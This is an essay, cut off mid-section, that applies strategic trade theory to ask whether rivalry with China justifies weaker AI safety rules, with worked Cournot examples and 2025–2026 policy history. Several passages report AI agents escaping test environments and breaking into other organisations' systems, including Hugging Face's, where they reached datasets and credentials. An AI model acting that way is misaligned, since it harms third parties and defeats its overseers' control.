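# Do strategic trade arguments for national champions justify relaxing AI safety rules?

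## What the argument claims and who makes it

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), the competition argument is the claim that a country should weaken its AI safety rules because otherwise a rival country will lead. A safety rule here is a legal duty on AI developers to test, report, secure, audit or hold back a system to prevent harm to others. Americans who make the argument nearly always mean China as the rival, while Europeans mean both China and the United States. The argument resembles strategic trade theory, which economists developed in the early 1980s. That theory shows that a government can sometimes raise national income by helping a home firm take profit from a foreign one, and governments have used similar reasoning to defend public money for aircraft and computer chips.

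US President Donald Trump briefly made the competition argument on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed.

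Trump's position on AI rules varied over the autumn. On 14 September, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick* (2026), he called efforts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and himself the only guardrail the technology needed. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The early November remark changes the argument from a reason to have no rules into a limit on how strict they may be. Amodei accepts a limit too. In The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), Pareesa Afreen reports his view that the US can slow down only as much as it can without China catching up.

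The argument holds only if three conditions are met. The rule must slow home firms, or raise their costs, by enough to matter. Firms in the rival country must not face a comparable burden. And the home country must lose more by falling behind than it gains from the harm the rule prevents. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, relied on the second condition in January 2025 when he said that an order by President Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". That may be true, but it doesn't establish how much the order slowed American companies or how much benefit it brought.

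### From a Facebook hearing to the AI Action Plan

The argument is older than the rules it now targets. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of millions of the site's users. If the country restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he warned, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Both this remark and Sacks's appear in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea. (Transformer's main funder is a foundation that also pays for work on catastrophic risks, so it has a side in this.)

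In March 2025 OpenAI used the argument throughout its comments on the Trump administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the comments mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including a request to loosen copyright limits on training data. OpenAI also wanted relief from state AI laws, reasoning that Chinese developers would gain if only American ones had to comply. The plan, published that July, opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarizes its regulatory part as "examining and removing onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead". In December 2025 Trump told technology executives that he wanted one simple federal rulebook because "we want to stay number one by a lot", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

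The companies have since shifted somewhat. In June 2026, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A month later, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, several leading laboratories wanted the government to step in. Fortune (2026) reports that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories wanted guidance that would hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. Among firms, the competition argument therefore supports *more* regulation, since one government can bind every firm under it. No government can bind both the US and China, and the Trump administration has rejected the nearest substitutes. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance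 of AI", as Common Dreams reported. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports the president's own refusal in early October.

Europe has its own version of the argument. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report on European competitiveness that heavy and overlapping regulation was one reason the continent had so few large technology firms. In July 2025, several dozen European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but left the duties on the most capable general models in place.

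Trump wants light rules because America is ahead, and the European companies wanted lighter ones because Europe is behind. Both positions lead to the same advice, so a country's place in the race can't do much to justify it. The case for relaxing a given rule depends on how much the rule changes the lead (how far one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's, in months or in measured capability) and what the lead is worth.

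### The rules in question

Safety rules may require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, before releasing it. They may also require the developer to tell an authority when something goes wrong, let an outsider check its work, or guard the model's weights (the file of numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run the model) against theft. In the strictest case, the developer must hold the model back.

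California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its main duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

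The EU AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Neither law requires a licence before release. Much of what the competition argument is aimed at today is therefore testing, documents and reporting, and it is an open question how many months of lead developers lose by complying.

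At the federal level the United States has mostly voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats;
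- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The first layer includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The signatories left room for later laws but took on no legal duty, so the accord is not a safety rule in the sense above. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies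 that signed already followed several of the practices. This makes it hard to say what the accord has changed.

A second voluntary arrangement, which stems from an executive order of 2 June 2026, gives the federal government early access to frontier systems for review. Its terms are confidential. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting on it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. In September, a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

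In the US, the competition argument has been used most directly in the fight over federal pre-emption, in which a federal measure overrides state law. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, and Trump then signed an executive order against what the White House called a costly patchwork of state laws. A White House framework for legislation to override those laws was still only a proposal in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in Congress with a three-year pre-emption, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The draft only partly weakens regulation. It would freeze state laws on AI development but also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice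 a year, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The dispute over state AI laws was still unsettled at the end of November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency can erase them (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive that change but think it could lead to a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

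### Oligopoly, rent, national champion, external harm

Most of what follows relies on four terms from economics. An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions visibly affect the others' profits. Boeing, for example, has to take Airbus's decisions into account. Frontier AI looks like an oligopoly at first sight, since the June draft bill named the four American laboratories it would audit.

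A rent is profit above what is needed to keep a firm in business. Suppose a company needs $10 billion a year to cover wages, computers and the return its investors could get elsewhere. If it takes in $13 billion, the extra $3 billion is rent. New firms would enter a crowded market and compete the rent away, but it can last in an oligopoly. Rents matter for trade policy because one country or another gets them. It is doubtful that AI companies earn any yet, but investors plainly expect them to. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. That price seems hard to justify without large rents later.

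A national champion is a domestic firm, or small group of firms, that a government favours so that it can beat foreign rivals. Airbus is the usual European example. The government may offer subsidies, a protected home market or public contracts. The competition argument adds lighter safety rules to this list. In the American case, the champion is a handful of laboratories that also compete with one another.

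External harm is harm to people other than a firm and its customers, such as smoke from a factory, so the firm does not count it as a cost. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The owners of those systems had no part in the tests. At the extreme, the same prospectus that described the $2 trillion warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". External harm is the ordinary economic reason for safety rules, because a firm left to itself will spend too little on preventing damage that other people bear.

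### Three versions of the claim

The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is unclear about what the winner gets. People who make it have at least three different prizes in mind and often switch between them.

The version of the argument closest to strategic trade theory is about profit. If a few firms will earn large rents from AI, a country is richer when those firms are its own. The News International cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Altman and Zuckerberg see the AI race mainly in economic terms, unlike Amodei.

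Another is lasting industrial advantage. A firm that leads now may learn faster, spread its costs over more customers, or set the technical standards that everyone else builds on, so its early lead helps it stay ahead. Sacks had this in mind when he said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view, a government could accept years of losses, provided the advantage lasts.

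The remaining version is about security. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat", according to the longer Associated Press report that ChinaTechNews.com ran as *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). This version does not depend on rents, because a country might want the lead for its military or intelligence value even if every AI company lost money forever. Showing that the profits are small would therefore not refute Johnson.

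| Version | What has to be true | Where it is tested |
|---|---|---|
| Leading brings profits | Rents exist, and a weaker rule moves them to the home country for less than the added harm costs | The five sections from "How a subsidy can move profit from a foreign firm to a home firm" to "What a government would have to know"; "Aircraft" |
| Leading brings lasting industrial advantages | Early leads feed themselves, and the gains stay at home | "Semiconductors"; "Aircraft" |
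| Leading brings security | A weaker rule lengthens the lead, and the longer lead makes the country safer on balance | "Leading for security instead of profit" |

"Lobbying and capture" bears on all three, since a company can invoke any of them when it wants a lighter rule.

When economists first showed that a subsidy could shift rents, many of their colleagues accepted the mathematics but still advised against the policy. The result depended on market conditions that might not hold, and other governments could retaliate. Officials would rarely know which industry to subsidize or by how much, and firms that stood to gain would lobby for subsidies whether or not the country benefited. The competition argument for weaker AI safety rules should be tested against the same objections. It also starts at a disadvantage compared with the case for subsidies, because weaker safety rules expose other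 people to harm, whereas subsidies cost taxpayers money.

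## How a subsidy can move profit from a foreign firm to a home firm

Before the 1980s, most trade theory gave a country no good reason to subsidise its exports. In a market with many competing firms, there are no excess profits to win, so a subsidy just lets foreigners buy the good for less than it cost to make, and taxpayers at home cover the difference. Yet governments kept paying such subsidies, and other governments kept complaining about them. In *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, Brander and Spencer (1984) offered an explanation that economists now call the Brander-Spencer model. In an oligopoly the price stays above cost, so a subsidy may pay for itself by winning sales from a foreign rival.

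"Strategic" in strategic trade policy refers to this rivalry between firms, in which each firm's best decision depends on what the others do. Spencer and Brander (2008) note in a later dictionary entry, *strategic trade policy*, that the word does not refer to military objectives or to the importance of an industry. Within this theory, the military value of AI is therefore not a reason to subsidise an AI company.

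### The model

One home firm and one foreign firm make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. High fixed costs keep other firms out. Placing all the buyers in a third country simplifies the accounting, because the national gain is then the home firm's profit minus what the subsidy costs taxpayers. The home government moves first and announces a subsidy for each unit exported. The two firms then simultaneously decide how much to produce. For now, the foreign government does nothing.

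The firms are in Cournot competition, which means that they choose quantities and the market sets the price. Each firm picks the quantity that earns it the most, given the quantity it expects from the other, and in equilibrium both expectations are right. This may sound odd, since most firms seem to set prices. But Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, proved that firms which first fix their production and then compete on price end up, under mild assumptions about demand, where Cournot firms would. The model therefore suits industries in which capacity takes a long time to build. (Where firms compete on price without fixing production first, the best policy can turn from a subsidy into a tax.)

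Let x be the home firm's output and y the foreign firm's. Their costs per unit are c and c*, the subsidy per unit is s, and the price is p. Leaving out fixed costs, which do not affect how much either firm produces, the profits are:

Home profit = (p − c + s)x

Foreign profit = (p − c*)y

Suppose demand is a straight line, so that p = a − x − y, where a is the price at which nobody would buy. Each firm's most profitable output, given the other's, is its best-response function:

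x = (a − c + s − y)/2

y = (a − c* − x)/2

In both lines the rival's output has a minus sign. When one firm sells one more unit, its rival does best to sell half a unit less, because the extra unit lowers the price and makes the rival's further sales worth less. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the term "strategic substitutes" for choices with this property in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. The result for subsidies depends on outputs being strategic substitutes, which they are whenever demand is a straight line and for many, but not all, curved demand functions.

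Solving the two equations together gives the outputs for any subsidy:

x = (a − 2c + c* + 2s)/3

y = (a − 2c* + c − s)/3

Each extra dollar of subsidy per unit therefore raises home output by two-thirds of a unit and cuts foreign output by one-third. The government chooses s to make the national gain as large as possible. The subsidy is income for the firm and an equal cost to taxpayers, so it cancels out of the national accounts and leaves (p − c)x. Putting in the outputs above and maximising gives the best subsidy:

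s = (a − 2c + c*)/4

This is positive whenever the home firm can sell anything at all without help.

### A worked example

Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and both firms have a unit cost of 40. The formula then gives a best subsidy of (100 − 80 + 40)/4 = 15.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Home firm's sales | 20 | 30 |
| Foreign firm's sales | 20 | 15 |
| Price | 60 | 55 |
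| Home firm's profit, including the subsidy | 400 | 900 |
| Cost to taxpayers | 0 | 450 |
| National gain (profit minus cost to taxpayers) | 400 | 450 |
| Foreign firm's profit | 400 | 225 |

The home country ends up 50 better off, while the foreign firm loses 175, so most of the foreign firm's loss does not reach the home country. Total output rises from 40 to 45, which lowers the price, and buyers in the third country gain 212.5 from paying less and buying more. Moving profit this way is rather wasteful for the two producers, whose combined profit (net of the subsidy) falls from 800 to 675.

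The home firm gains 500, of which 450 is taxpayers' money. It would lobby for the subsidy even if the country gained nothing.

The national gain of 50 comes entirely from the foreign firm cutting its output in response to a more aggressive competitor, which holds the price up. If the foreign firm ignored the subsidy and kept selling 20, the home firm, receiving an extra 15 per unit, would sell 27.5, and the price would drop to 52.5. Net of the subsidy, the country would earn about 344, less than the 400 it earned before, because the home firm would be selling too much at too low a price.

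The same logic determines the size of the subsidy. When the home firm sells one more unit, its rival cuts output by half a unit. This raises the price by 0.5 on each of the 30 units the home firm sells, a gain of 15. A Cournot firm ignores this gain because it takes its rival's output as fixed. A subsidy of 15 per unit equals the gain the firm ignores.

### Why the government has to commit

The home firm can't get the higher profit from selling 30 just by announcing that it will do so, because the foreign firm has no reason to believe it. If the foreign firm cut its sales to 15, an unsubsidised home firm would do best to sell 22.5, not 30, and would earn about 506. The foreign firm can work this out, so it ignores the announcement and both firms go back to selling 20. A subsidy of 15 makes the threat credible because selling 30 is then the home firm's best reply to 15.

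Brander and Spencer proved that the best subsidy puts the home firm in exactly the position it would have if it could choose its output first and its rival had to respond. Economists call a firm that chooses first a Stackelberg leader. Leahy and Neary (2010), in *Oligopoly and Trade*, write that the government in effect transfers its own first-mover advantage to the firm.

The government can do this only if it keeps its promise. Once the foreign firm has cut its sales to 15, the country would do best if the home firm sold 22.5, so the government has a reason to cancel the subsidy before the home firm produces. A foreign firm that foresees the cancellation won't cut its sales. *Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander, 1995) analyzes a similar game in which a government that can reverse its policy gets the same result as if it had done nothing.

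Brander and Spencer did not model why a government would be more believable than a firm, but they suggested in a footnote that governments have reputations to protect. Their companion paper, *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983), adds that bureaucracies are slow. If a government takes years to change a tax rate, it is hard to persuade it to abandon one. They also noted that the model would not apply to a country "where the government follows the directions of a corporation".

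The firm can also move before the government does. Brander cites Carmichael's work on the US Export-Import Bank, which subsidises foreign purchases of American goods. A former chairman of the bank had told Congress that exporters such as Boeing set their prices before the bank decided how much to help. In Carmichael's model, a firm that expects this help raises its price, the government then offsets the increase dollar for dollar, and the country would lose nothing by abolishing the programme. A firm that knows its government will step in whenever it struggles is in a similar position.

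### Why firms that "need" help are the worst targets

In the formula, the best subsidy rises as the home firm's cost falls or its rival's cost rises. If the home firm's unit cost in the example were 30, the best subsidy would rise to 20 and the national gain from it to about 89. At a cost of 50, the best subsidy falls to 10 and the gain to about 22. At a cost of 70, the firm can't sell anything without a subsidy, and the best subsidy is zero.

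With straight-line demand and constant unit costs, the gain from the subsidy always equals one-eighth of what the firm would have earned unaided, before fixed costs, so it is small when the firm earns little. Brander concludes that firms that "need" help to compete are the least attractive targets for it, which is contrary to how governments usually choose whom to help. As far as profit goes, the model gives more support to Trump, who wants to favour firms because they are ahead, than to the European companies that asked for relief because they are behind.

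The calculations so far assume that raising a dollar of tax costs the economy exactly a dollar. But taxes discourage some work and investment, and Brander mentions estimates that put the cost of raising a dollar between $1.17 and $1.56. At $1.17, the best subsidy in the example drops from 15 to about 5, and the national gain from 50 to about 8. Above $1.33, the best subsidy is zero. J. Peter Neary similarly concluded in *Cost Asymmetries in International Subsidy Games* that subsidies are worthwhile only if public money costs surprisingly little to raise, and then only for firms that would be highly profitable anyway. I suspect many people who cite the theory in favour of national champions have a much larger gain in mind.

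A market with room for only one firm is an important exception. In an example from Spencer and Brander's dictionary entry, Boeing and Airbus are each deciding whether to build a new aircraft. A firm that enters alone earns 50, but if both enter, each loses 5. Europe promises Airbus 6 if it enters. Airbus now makes money whatever Boeing does, so it enters and Boeing stays out. Airbus earns 56, including 6 from taxpayers, and Europe is up to 50 better off. If Airbus had an even chance of winning the market without help, the expected gain is 25. Here a small subsidy has a large effect, and Airbus might not have entered without it. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on Boeing not having entered already. But this case is closer to what people mean when they say that the winner of the AI race takes everything.

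### Subsidies for research

The 1983 paper came before the better-known export model and is more complicated, because the firms do research before they sell. The government first sets a subsidy for research and development (R&D). Both firms then choose how much R&D to do, and finally they choose their output, again in Cournot competition. R&D lowers a firm's unit cost. In the example above, research that cut the home firm's unit cost from 40 to 25 would change both firms' sales as the subsidy of 15 did, but the country would pay for the research.

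Firms in this model already use R&D as a weapon. Each one does more of it than it needs to produce its output as cheaply as possible, because a lower cost makes its rival sell less. A subsidy pushes the home firm further in the same direction. The foreign firm normally responds by cutting its own R&D, and the home country gains for the same reason as before. (If the foreign firm would respond with more R&D, which Spencer and Brander consider unusual, the government should tax research instead.)

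In Spencer and Brander's model, a government that can also subsidise exports should do so and *tax* R&D. The export subsidy leads the rival to cut back, and the tax stops the home firm from overspending on research. They still considered R&D subsidies more relevant, because international trade rules restricted export subsidies. Leahy and Neary later found that, in most simple forms of the model, an investment subsidy remains the best policy under a wider range of market conditions than an export subsidy does. Their version allows investment to improve a product as well as make it cheaper.

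This version is closer to AI, where companies spend heavily to develop a model before they can sell it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025 on computing for R&D. Computing for R&D was also the largest expense at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, at 45% and 59% of expenses over parts of the same year. Most of this money may go to finding out what works. Only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released, according to Epoch AI.

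If most of the cost is exploration, as that last figure suggests, a competitor who learns what worked can copy the result for much less. In the 1983 model, research lowers costs only for the firm that does it. But when the findings leak, a subsidy to the home firm's research also helps the foreign firm, which then has less reason to retreat.

AI companies also seem quite able to commit themselves. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who goes through Anthropic's share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. In these models, the government contributes only a promise that the firm could not make credibly by itself. Neary and Leahy (2000), in *Strategic Trade and Industrial Policy Towards Dynamic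 Oligopolies*, show that if the home firm can commit as well as its government can, and so influence its rival just as much, the best subsidy is zero. Big contracts don't prove that AI companies can commit that well, because the companies can renegotiate and their rivals are signing contracts at the same time. Still, a company that has already promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars needs less government help to make its plans credible.

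### What Brander and Spencer claimed

Neither paper recommends subsidies. Spencer and Brander wrote in 1983 that their analysis was "not in any sense" a recommendation of industrial strategy. They wanted to explain why governments behave as they do, and they doubted that any real government had the information or the singlemindedness to set the subsidy correctly. The export paper ends with warnings that subsidies deserve suspicion because public money may cost more than it seems to, and that a plausible national reason for paying them may encourage firms to spend their effort on getting them.

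The two economists did claim that a government acting alone can have a real incentive to subsidise. Later work more firmly supports the broader claim that competition among a few firms almost always gives a government an apparent reason to intervene in some way. In 1995, Brander called this perhaps the theory's most robust finding. Whether the government should subsidise or tax depends on the details of the market. Brander also thought that the one-off gains, while larger than in older trade models, still seemed modest.

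In the original models, every exporting country has the same incentive to subsidise, but if they all do, together they end up poorer than if none had, and much of the difference goes to the buyers. Brander and Spencer took this as an argument for international rules against subsidies, and expected the rules to need regular reinforcement because each country would be tempted to cheat. Economists have since found some exceptions. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) adds products that become more valuable as more people use them, and lets one of the two countries buy the goods as well as make them. Both countries can then gain from a contest that includes R&D subsidies, but only if this network effect is strong and the two firms' products are weak substitutes or work better together. Rival general-purpose AI models probably fail the second condition,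 because they do much the same jobs for much the same customers.

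## What changes when the help is a weaker safety rule instead of a subsidy

A subsidy moves money from taxpayers to the home firm, so the two amounts cancel out in the national accounts. A weaker safety rule also lowers the home firm's costs, but it harms the people the rule protected. In the early 1990s several economists worked out how the Brander-Spencer result changes when governments let factories pollute to help exporters beat foreign rivals. Most of their reasoning applies to AI if "emission standard" is replaced with "safety rule".

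### Weak standards as a hidden subsidy

*Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade* (Barrett, 1994) is the central paper. It uses the Brander-Spencer model but adds pollution from production, which stays in the producing country. Each government limits its firm's emissions before the firms choose their output. It has no other tool, so it cannot subsidise or tax exports.

Barrett gave "weak" an exact meaning. A firm can usually remove the first bit of pollution cheaply, but each further bit costs more. The efficient limit is the one at which removing another unit would cost exactly as much as the damage that unit does. A standard is weak if removing another unit would cost less than the damage, so that without a foreign rival the country would do better to tighten it. Barrett showed that a government may still gain from a weak standard when firms compete in quantities. The home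 firm's costs fall, it sells more, and the foreign firm retreats, just as it would if the home firm had received a subsidy. (Where firms compete on price, the result can turn round and favour standards that are stricter than the efficient ones.)

Weakening the limit slightly benefits the country because, at the efficient limit, letting the firm emit one more unit saves it about as much as the extra damage costs the country. The rival's retreat is therefore almost pure gain. As the limit loosens further, the extra damage exceeds the firm's saving, and the difference erodes that gain.

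Antoniou, Koundouri and Tsakiris (2010), in *Information Disclosure Under Different Modes of Regulation*, use a version of this model simple enough to work through with numbers. Suppose the price is again 100 minus total output and each firm's unit cost is 40, before the cost of removing pollution. Each unit of output creates one unit of pollution. Removing *a* units costs *a*²/2, and emitting *z* units does damage of *z*²/2. If both countries set efficient limits, each firm makes about 17.1 units and emits 8.6. If only the home government then relaxes its limit, its best choice is to allow 9.9. Pollution rises by 16% and the damage from it by about a third, while the country's net gain is 0.4%. An export subsidy, combined with a limit that still balances the cost of removing pollution against the damage, would gain the country 2.4%. Pollution would rise by a similar amount, but only because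 the firm would make more.

Barrett also found, in general terms, that weak standards improve competitiveness less efficiently than an export or R&D subsidy. In *Optimal environmental policy differentials in open economies under emissions constraints*, Withagen, Florax and Mulatu (2007) credit Michael Rauscher with the underlying point that lax rules, unlike other subsidies, harm society by increasing pollution.

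In these models, a government chooses a weaker rule over a subsidy, the better tool, only when it can't use the subsidy. Sturm (2003), in *Trade and the Environment*, notes that Barrett pointed out in a footnote that the incentive to relax standards disappears once the government can use trade taxes. Neary (2006) gives the fullest treatment in *International Trade and the Environment*, rederiving the results of Barrett and others within one framework. A government with both tools should use the subsidy to win rents and set the environmental rule as if there were no foreign rival. Neary concluded that an inefficient rule is defensible only as "a surrogate for some other policy" that the government can't use.

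The economists who built these models had reason to assume that governments couldn't use subsidies, since world trade agreements restrict them. But governments have still put a great deal of public money into aircraft and computer chips. Anyone who uses strategic trade theory to argue for weaker AI safety rules therefore needs to explain why the government can't subsidize the firms instead.

Governments also have a motive to set stricter rules. Kennedy (1994), in *Equilibrium Pollution Taxes in Open Economies with Imperfect Competition*, distinguished a country's incentive to lower its pollution tax to capture rents from its incentive to raise the tax so that some dirty production moves abroad. The second incentive is probably weak for AI, since people can use a model, and be harmed by it, far from where its developer works.

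### How much harm is too much

The example from the previous section shows how large the case for relaxing a rule can be. Each firm has a unit cost of 40 and sells 20 units at a price of 60. Suppose 6 of the home firm's 40 is spent complying with a safety rule that foreign firms don't face. For an AI company, this could be the cost of screening every request for misuse. The rule prevents harm worth *h* per unit sold, all of it to people in the home country. (These numbers are invented too.) An ordinary cost-benefit test would keep the rule if *h* is above 6.

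If the government drops the rule, the home firm's unit cost falls to 34. It sells 24 units, the foreign firm sells 18, and the price falls to 58. The home firm's profit rises by 176, from 400 to 576, but all 24 of its units are now less safe, which causes harm of 24*h*. The country gains overall only if *h* is below 7.33.

Rivalry therefore raises the break-even point from 6 to 7.33, so the competition argument changes the answer only for rules that prevent harm of between 6 and 7.33 per unit. If a rule prevents harm of 10 per unit, dropping it would leave the country with 336 instead of 400. A rule that prevents harm of only 5 per unit costs more than it is worth, whether or not the country is competing with China.

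For small changes, the break-even harm is four-thirds of the cost saved. When the home firm's unit cost falls by a dollar, the foreign firm sells a third of a unit less, which keeps the price a third of a dollar higher than it would otherwise be on everything the home firm sells. The country gains the dollar saved plus that third. For larger changes the ratio is lower (7.33 is 1.22 times 6), because the extra sales also do harm. With straight-line demand, rivalry therefore adds at most a third to the weight a regulator should give compliance costs. A regulator could allow for this by counting $30 million of compliance costs as $40 million, which would not change the decision on a rule that prevents $100 million of harm.

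As with the subsidy, the home firm would want the change even if the country lost by it.

### Harm to third parties

This kind of harm can fall on another company, as it did in July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, stop it and find out what the agents had reached, and without some legal claim OpenAI would bear none of the cost of that work.

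Legal claims soon followed. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the advocacy group behind a September suit as arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, covers another suit, brought in California in November. A coalition of 15 states contends that the model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

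These cases affect the calculation because liability can make a firm pay for the harm it does to others. If courts made the home firm in the example pay for all the harm it did, it would keep spending 6 per unit whenever *h* was above 6, whether or not a rule required it. Dropping the rule would then shift no rents. In practice, victims can't always prove who harmed them, and no company could pay for a very large disaster, so liability only partly replaces safety rules.

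The models also seem unable to deal with "small but finite probabilities of cataclysmic events", as Neary admitted. He thought covering such events was the most important way to extend them. The example treats *h* as a known average. For an AI system that will probably do little damage but might do an enormous amount, two careful people could give values of *h* that differ by a factor of a hundred. That disagreement matters far more than the difference between 6 and 7.33.

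### Paying for compliance

The government could instead keep the rule and pay the home firm's compliance cost of 6 per unit. The firm then competes exactly as it would without the rule, and the rule still protects the same people.

| | Keep the rule | Drop the rule | Keep the rule and pay for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home firm's sales | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Foreign firm's sales | 20 | 18 | 18 |
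| Price | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Home firm's profit | 400 | 576 | 576 |
| Cost to taxpayers | 0 | 0 | 144 |
| Harm at home | 0 | 24*h* | 0 |
| National gain | 400 | 576 − 24*h* | 432 |

Paying for compliance beats dropping the rule whenever *h* is above 6, which is also the point above which the rule is worth its cost. So rivalry with the foreign firm doesn't turn a good rule into a bad one at any value of *h*. This illustrates Neary's division of labour, in which the foreign firm is a reason to give the home firm money and the size of the harm determines whether to have the rule.

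Public money costs the country more than its face value. At $1.17 per dollar, the low end of the range that Brander cites, the payment of 144 costs about 168, and paying for compliance yields 407.5 instead of 432. That is still better than leaving the firm to bear the cost, but dropping the rule is now the best choice whenever *h* is below about 7.02. Once a dollar of public money costs more than about $1.22, the government does better not to pay, and the choice is again between keeping the rule and dropping it, with the break-even at *h* = 7.33. At $1.56, the top of the range, paying would yield only about 351.

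A weaker rule helps the firm without raising taxes, which is a real argument for relaxing rules and probably the best one strategic trade theory offers. But it applies only to harms between 6 and 7.33 per unit, since a more harmful product fails the test however expensive public money is. It also assumes that the government doesn't pay for the damage. If it does, through emergency services or repairs to public systems, every dollar of harm costs the country $1.17 as well, and paying for compliance again beats dropping the rule once harm exceeds 6 per unit.

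In the Brander-Spencer model, the foreign firm retreats only if it believes the help will last. Supporters of lighter rules might argue that a government can change a rule more quickly than it can get a subsidy through a legislature. But that speed may make the foreign firm doubt that the help will last, since the government can presumably restore the rule just as quickly after the next accident.

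### Fixed costs and delay

So far we have assumed that the rule costs the firm something on every unit it sells. But the cost of much of what current AI laws require doesn't depend on sales. A company pays the same to test a new model, write a report about it or hire an auditor whether the model then has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

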